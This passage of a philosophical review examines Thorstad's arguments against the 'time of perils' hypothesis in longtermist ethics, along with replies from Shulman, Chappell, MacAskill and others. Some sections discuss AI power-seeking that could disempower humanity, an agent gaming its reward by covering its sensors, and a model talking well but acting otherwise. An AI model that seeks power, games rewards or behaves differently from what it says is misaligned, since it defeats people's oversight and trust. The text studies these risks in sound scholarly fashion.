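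In a September 2022 forum comment quoted on the reference page *time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman gave the fullest list of ways technology could end the danger. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from every natural disaster, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation to stop biological threats. He also expects that countries outside a nuclear war will be able to withstand nuclear winter, that local production will allow supply chains to regrow, and that space colonies will survive disasters elsewhere. He thinks aligned AI will block misaligned AI, and that advanced technology will make policies stable, so that AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

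Shulman does not say how likely each development is. Most of them address known dangers, so Thorstad can still ask what will protect us from the next dangerous invention. Aligned AI and permanent enforcement could also address dangers nobody has thought of yet, which is why the case for a lasting fall in risk depends heavily on AI.

AI can end the time of perils only if it becomes powerful soon and humanity survives its arrival. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad questions how fast AI will develop. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

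Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need very strong evidence, because fast growth often levels off. In 1960, one model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at their usual pace only because research spending grew enormously.

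But chips did keep improving, and AI might supply the extra research effort itself. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. This weakens Thorstad's doubt, because AI now helps build better AI in practice, but it does not show that the extra effort will keep outpacing the growing difficulty until AI is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

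The time of perils hypothesis doesn't require growth as fast as the growth Bostrom describes. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for many versions of the singularity hypothesis. But twenty years is short if the perilous period is measured in centuries. Even at 2% a year, the same increase would take about 350 years. So the pessimist could accept much of Thorstad's case against a sudden explosion and still expect powerful AI in time.

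In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines an argument that humanity may not survive the arrival of such AI. Power is useful for almost any goal, so many people fear that AI systems with very different goals will all seek it and disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument therefore has to show that many AI systems would pursue power even at the cost of permanently disempowering humanity.

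Thorstad accepts that training can give AI systems bad goals. One simulated agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. But he thinks systems trained on a vast range of human writing are less likely to make such crude mistakes. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when pursuing a goal.

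If Thorstad is right about power-seeking, AI is less dangerous, but it could still protect humanity from other threats. Ord puts the existential risk from misaligned AI at one in ten over the next century. His estimates for the other dangers people create come to nearly 9%, so a pessimist could still hope that well-behaved AI would reduce those. Doubts about rapid progress, by contrast, make both the danger from AI and its protection against other threats less likely to come soon.

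### Whether the safety would last

Even if powerful AI arrives soon and does no harm, risk might not stay low for good. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a follow-up to the first post, Rendall suggests that superintelligent AI may be a one-time risk, and that if humanity survives it, a benign AI in sole control of the world could neutralise the other existential risks. He agrees with Thorstad that the AI would have to do so permanently, and thinks this is possible, even if unlikely.

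One reader of Thorstad's forum post doubted that AI could stay true to good human values for millions of years, or coordinate with AIs in distant colonies that might have different values. Thorstad warned that risk might fall ten-thousandfold within two centuries but rise again from time to time, since more destructive technologies will be developed and reckless leaders may return. Even rare returns to high risk would greatly shorten humanity's expected survival. If risk were negligible except for one century in every hundred, when it returned to 20%, it would average about 0.2% per century. Humanity could then expect to last about 500 centuries, compared with about 10,000 at a steady 0.01%.

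Shulman answers that AI systems could enforce the same policies indefinitely, without relying on each new generation of leaders to renew them. This is the most direct reply to Thorstad's challenge, because such systems could also prevent people from developing or using new weapons. But they would be very hard to remove if their values were bad, and a permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe.

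## How likely a lasting fall in risk must be, and whether the present is pivotal

Someone who finds every argument for a lasting fall in risk weak can still think there is a small chance that one of them is right. If the future after the fall would be valuable enough, that chance may be enough to support the pessimist's case for reducing risk. Thorstad agreed when a reader raised this on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils, with a short perilous period and very low risk afterwards, makes reducing risk astronomically valuable.

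### How small a credence will do

In the most favourable case in Thorstad's table, with two perilous centuries and a risk of 0.01% per century afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160v. A person who gives that case a credence of 1%, and otherwise expects risk to stay at 20% per century, should value the cut at about 1.7v. That is 17 times its value if risk were certain to stay high, but it is far from astronomical. At a credence of one in a million, the case adds almost nothing to the value of the cut.

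A tiny credence is enough only if the safe future is also far larger or longer than in the table. Suppose humanity fills the solar system once it is safe, so that each century from then on is worth a billion times as much as this one. The cut is then worth about 160 billion v, and even at a credence of one in a million its expected value is about 160,000v.

High risk now and low risk later must also occur in the same scenario. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that risk is 40% in every century and that it is zero in every century. On average, she expects a 20% risk this century and a very long future, but reducing this century's risk does little to secure that future. If risk is 40% in every century, humanity soon dies out even if it survives this one, and if risk is always zero, there is none to reduce.

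### Thorstad's answers

Thorstad gave four reasons why his concession does not settle the matter. One is that each doubt reduces the expected value of helping the far future by orders of magnitude. Suppose the best ways of helping the far future seem 10^15 times as good as the best ways of helping people now. A credence of one in 100,000 in the time of perils cuts that advantage to 10^10. Doubt about the moral theory might cut it by another factor of ten, and so might the possibility that the future will be bad. Thorstad calls this "shedding zeroes", and he hopes that many doubts together can eliminate the advantage even though no single objection could.

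For the pessimist, credence in a temporary fall in risk also adds much less to the value of reducing risk now than credence in a permanent fall does. If risk returns to 20% for one century in every hundred, a 10% cut now is worth about 8v, compared with 160v if the fall is permanent. Thorstad thinks a permanent fall is harder to argue for without superintelligent AI.

His third answer is that knowing how small a credence would be enough gives nobody a reason to hold it, so the pessimist still has to argue for it. Thorstad's fourth answer is that this argument is needed because the hypothesis has a very low prior, the probability it deserves before any argument. Few quantities in nature rise, drop to an almost unnoticeable level and then stay there forever. He suggested that people who had heard no reason to expect this pattern would give it less than one chance in a million, or perhaps in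 a billion.

### How surprising a lasting fall would be

One commenter disputed the low prior. The commenter argued that most of the surprise in the time of perils hypothesis comes from its claim that risk has risen so high, which the pessimist already accepts. The commenter saw no reason to think risk is much more likely to stay high than to fall again, and wanted strong arguments for lasting high risk before giving a fall a probability of less than 10%.

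Another commenter replied that only a quick and deep fall in risk helps the pessimist, and that many patterns leave risk high on average. Risk might keep rising, or swing up and down over long periods. If it changes only in rare jumps, the present level will probably last. The first commenter conceded that overlooking the swings was a large mistake, and that priors alone might lower the credence in a fall to between 10% and 0.1%, but not to one in 100,000.

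The first commenter also compared humanity's risk with the risks individuals face. Someone who catches a dangerous disease or gets shot at usually either dies or returns to roughly her earlier risk. Her risk of dying almost never stays at one in four for many periods in a row, but it rarely drops far below its old level either. For humanity, a return to the old level would reach the best row of Thorstad's table, since Ord puts natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century.

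A prior of one in a billion is hard to defend for a pattern as broad as "risk rises and then falls". It becomes easier to defend with each added detail, such as a ten-thousandfold drop within two centuries that never reverses in a million years. But as the second commenter said, technology drives the risk, so we can't learn much from the shapes of curves without thinking about technology.

In its 2023 report, Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that the AI version of the argument may need. Six concern high risk now, five concern AI's power to reduce risk and keep it low, five concern the value of the future, and two concern morality. The premises include that aligned AI stays aligned indefinitely, that no bad actor ever controls it, and that humanity meets no aliens. Rethink Priorities considers a low credence in the full set reasonable, and warns that anyone who relies on that set alone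 must be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in 260,000. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. The report offers such figures only as illustrations, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. An AI able to prevent pandemics, for instance, is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned AI.

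The package also contains much more than a fall in risk. A pessimist who accepts totalism already grants the premises about present danger and morality. Only five premises concern the fall itself, and multiplying their probabilities at 50% each gives about 3%. That is far above one in a million, though the 50% figure is no better supported for five premises than for 18.

### The dispute with Chappell

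Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99% of possibilities imply, unless an equally vast possible harm cancels it out. Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive". Chappell objects that neither claim is enough to undermine the case for reducing risk, and that Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly improbable.

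In a 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad replies that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He thinks people should reject such stories as implausible instead of giving each one a small probability and adding up the results. The strong time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims: risk is 10–20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stays low for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad does not find it obvious that this combination deserves a credence near 1%.

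He adds that longtermists give the same reply to other objections, which leaves them relying on ever smaller probabilities. Some philosophers recommend ignoring probabilities below a threshold, and the thresholds Thorstad cites range from about 10^-5 down to 5 × 10^-16. The product of several small credences can fall below even the lowest of these, though this will not trouble someone who accepts fanaticism.

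Chappell replied that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils, and that he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for a particular probability. Another commenter argued that people want to avoid extinction and will work towards safety, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols. This is a good reason to treat the two scenarios differently and to give a lasting fall in risk more credence, though pessimists themselves complain that the world has done little about existential risk so far.

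Thorstad also said that his papers state no credence because academic readers would object to a probability he had not adequately supported, and referees would make him remove it. He added that nearly all his readers are already more sceptical than he is of many of the claims he criticises. Chappell replied that his complaint was that Thorstad never tells readers of the paper that the key question is whether the probability is negligible, and that he had not asked for Thorstad's own figure. Chappell is right about this, because Thorstad could state how small the probability would have to be without estimating it. But Thorstad had granted the substance of the point on the forum well before Chappell wrote.

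A commenter under Chappell's post argued that a 10% credence in a lasting fall in risk is overconfident too, because it requires near certainty that humanity would survive each of many later centuries. They withdrew the argument after noticing that the risk in the nth century only has to fall to about 1/n for the expected value of the future to be infinite.

The mathematics is correct, but the total grows very slowly. If risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, then 1/7 and so on, humanity can expect only about 58 more centuries within the next billion years. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 1.5v over that period. If value grows linearly, the same cut is worth about a million v. So a gradual decline in risk can replace a sudden one, but only if later centuries are worth much more than this one.

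### Two routes to a pivotal present

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill makes the idea more precise in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He measures a time's influence by the expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. In his version of the hinge claim, people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

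MacAskill describes two views that could support the claim that the present is pivotal. One is the time of perils, under which the present is pivotal only if risk is unusually high now and people can do an unusual amount to reduce it. He says that if risk stayed high indefinitely, the grounds for thinking that reducing it is enormously valuable would no longer hold, and Thorstad reaches the same conclusion. The other view is value lock-in, under which some technology, most likely AI more intelligent than people, may allow whoever controls it to fix the values that guide civilisation from then on.

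MacAskill doubts that the present is the hinge on either view. His first argument assumes that people should reason as if they were random members of the set of all people, past, present and future. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising even that probability to one in ten would take evidence about three million times as strong as a typical positive result from a medical trial.

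He thinks it is more likely that the reasoning is mistaken than that we live at the hinge of history, because events close at hand always seem important. More than two thousand years ago, for example, the Chinese adviser Li Si urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

His other argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves, knew of no way to prevent extinction, and accepted slavery and torture. That person would have done more good by passing resources on to people today than by spending them. If knowledge and moral understanding keep improving, people in the future will be more influential than we are.

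MacAskill grants that the present is unusual, since humanity lives on one planet and its economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. Fast growth makes it more likely that people will soon invent something decisive, but he thinks this is better evidence that the pivotal time falls somewhere in the next few thousand years than that it falls within our lifetimes.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis is different from Parfit's. MacAskill's definition assumes that humanity will survive and spread through space, so anyone who knew the claim was true would have no reason to worry about extinction, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected future population be astronomical. The prior is then no longer tiny, because it is the average of 1/N over the possible population sizes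 N, and small populations contribute most to that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is at least one in 77,000.

This greatly weakens the first argument, but the odds are still long. The one in 77,000 figure comes entirely from the possibility that humanity dies out soon. If humanity has a vast future, MacAskill's original figure still applies.

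Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent winning people over to altruism as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. If investment meant any use of resources aimed at the distant future, everything longtermists do would be investment. Even if later spending does more good than earlier spending, the same may be true of investing. If the two had always been equally good, the rising trend would give nobody a reason to invest rather than spend.

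Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, surveyed six definitions from the literature and proposed a seventh. They asked whether each centres on human agency, bears on decisions, and has implications for how resources are used. None fully met all three criteria. They conclude that strong action against existential risk does not depend on showing that the present is the most critical time, and recommend looking at specific risks and decisions instead.

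### Comparing centuries

Neither Thorstad nor MacAskill works out how influence would change from century to century in Thorstad's models, but it is simple to do for one specific decision, a 10% cut in the current century's risk. Assume that the same resources buy the same proportional cut at every date. If risk and value are constant, the cut is worth 0.1v in every century that humanity reaches, so no century stands out. If risk is 20% for five centuries and 0.01% afterwards, the values are:

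| Perilous centuries left, counting the current one | Value of a 10% cut in that century |
|---|---|
| 5 | 82v |
| 4 | 102v |
| 3 | 128v |
| 2 | 160v |
| 1 | 200v |
| 0 | 0.1v |

Every perilous century is hundreds of times more influential than the safe ones, which fits Parfit's claim about the next few centuries. But the present is the least influential of the five, because people in the last one have only one century's danger left to survive. A cut in risk would be worth 200v in that last century, but humanity has only a 41% chance of reaching it. Seen from today, waiting until then is therefore worth 82v, no more than acting now. MacAskill counts the chance of dying out first as a reason to discount the future, not as part of a century's influence, so on his definition the last perilous century is the hinge. Nobody knows in advance which century that is, and if a donor waits one century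 too long, the cut is worth only 0.1v.

If Thorstad is right that a lasting fall in risk is improbable, today's danger is little reason to think the present is pivotal. The present could still be pivotal if values can be locked in now, which his critique doesn't rule out, but lasting risk would limit how long those values mattered. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, values fixed today could be expected to guide humanity for only about four more centuries. They would matter for much longer if locking them in also ended the danger, as Shulman hopes AI enforcement will, or if they belonged to AI systems that outlived humanity. Thorstad's models leave out the last possibility because they count no value after human extinction.

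### Spending now or later

MacAskill doubts that the present is unusually pivotal, which is a reason to save resources for later. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If returns exceeded economic growth by one percentage point a year, the fund's share of the world economy would grow sevenfold over the same period. He argues that unless the present offers exceptional opportunities, altruists should generally invest, either financially or by increasing the number of people who share their aims.

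In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad instead suggests that consequentialists may do better to help people alive today if risk stays high. His reason is that lasting risk also makes saving for the future less valuable, because people may not be there to benefit.

The risk of extinction is a weak reason against saving money for a century or two. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving 200 years, so MacAskill's fund would still grow about 11,000-fold in expectation. High risk matters more for what the money could achieve by then. If the danger has not passed, donors two centuries from now will be able to help people alive then, but will find it as hard as donors today to secure a long future.
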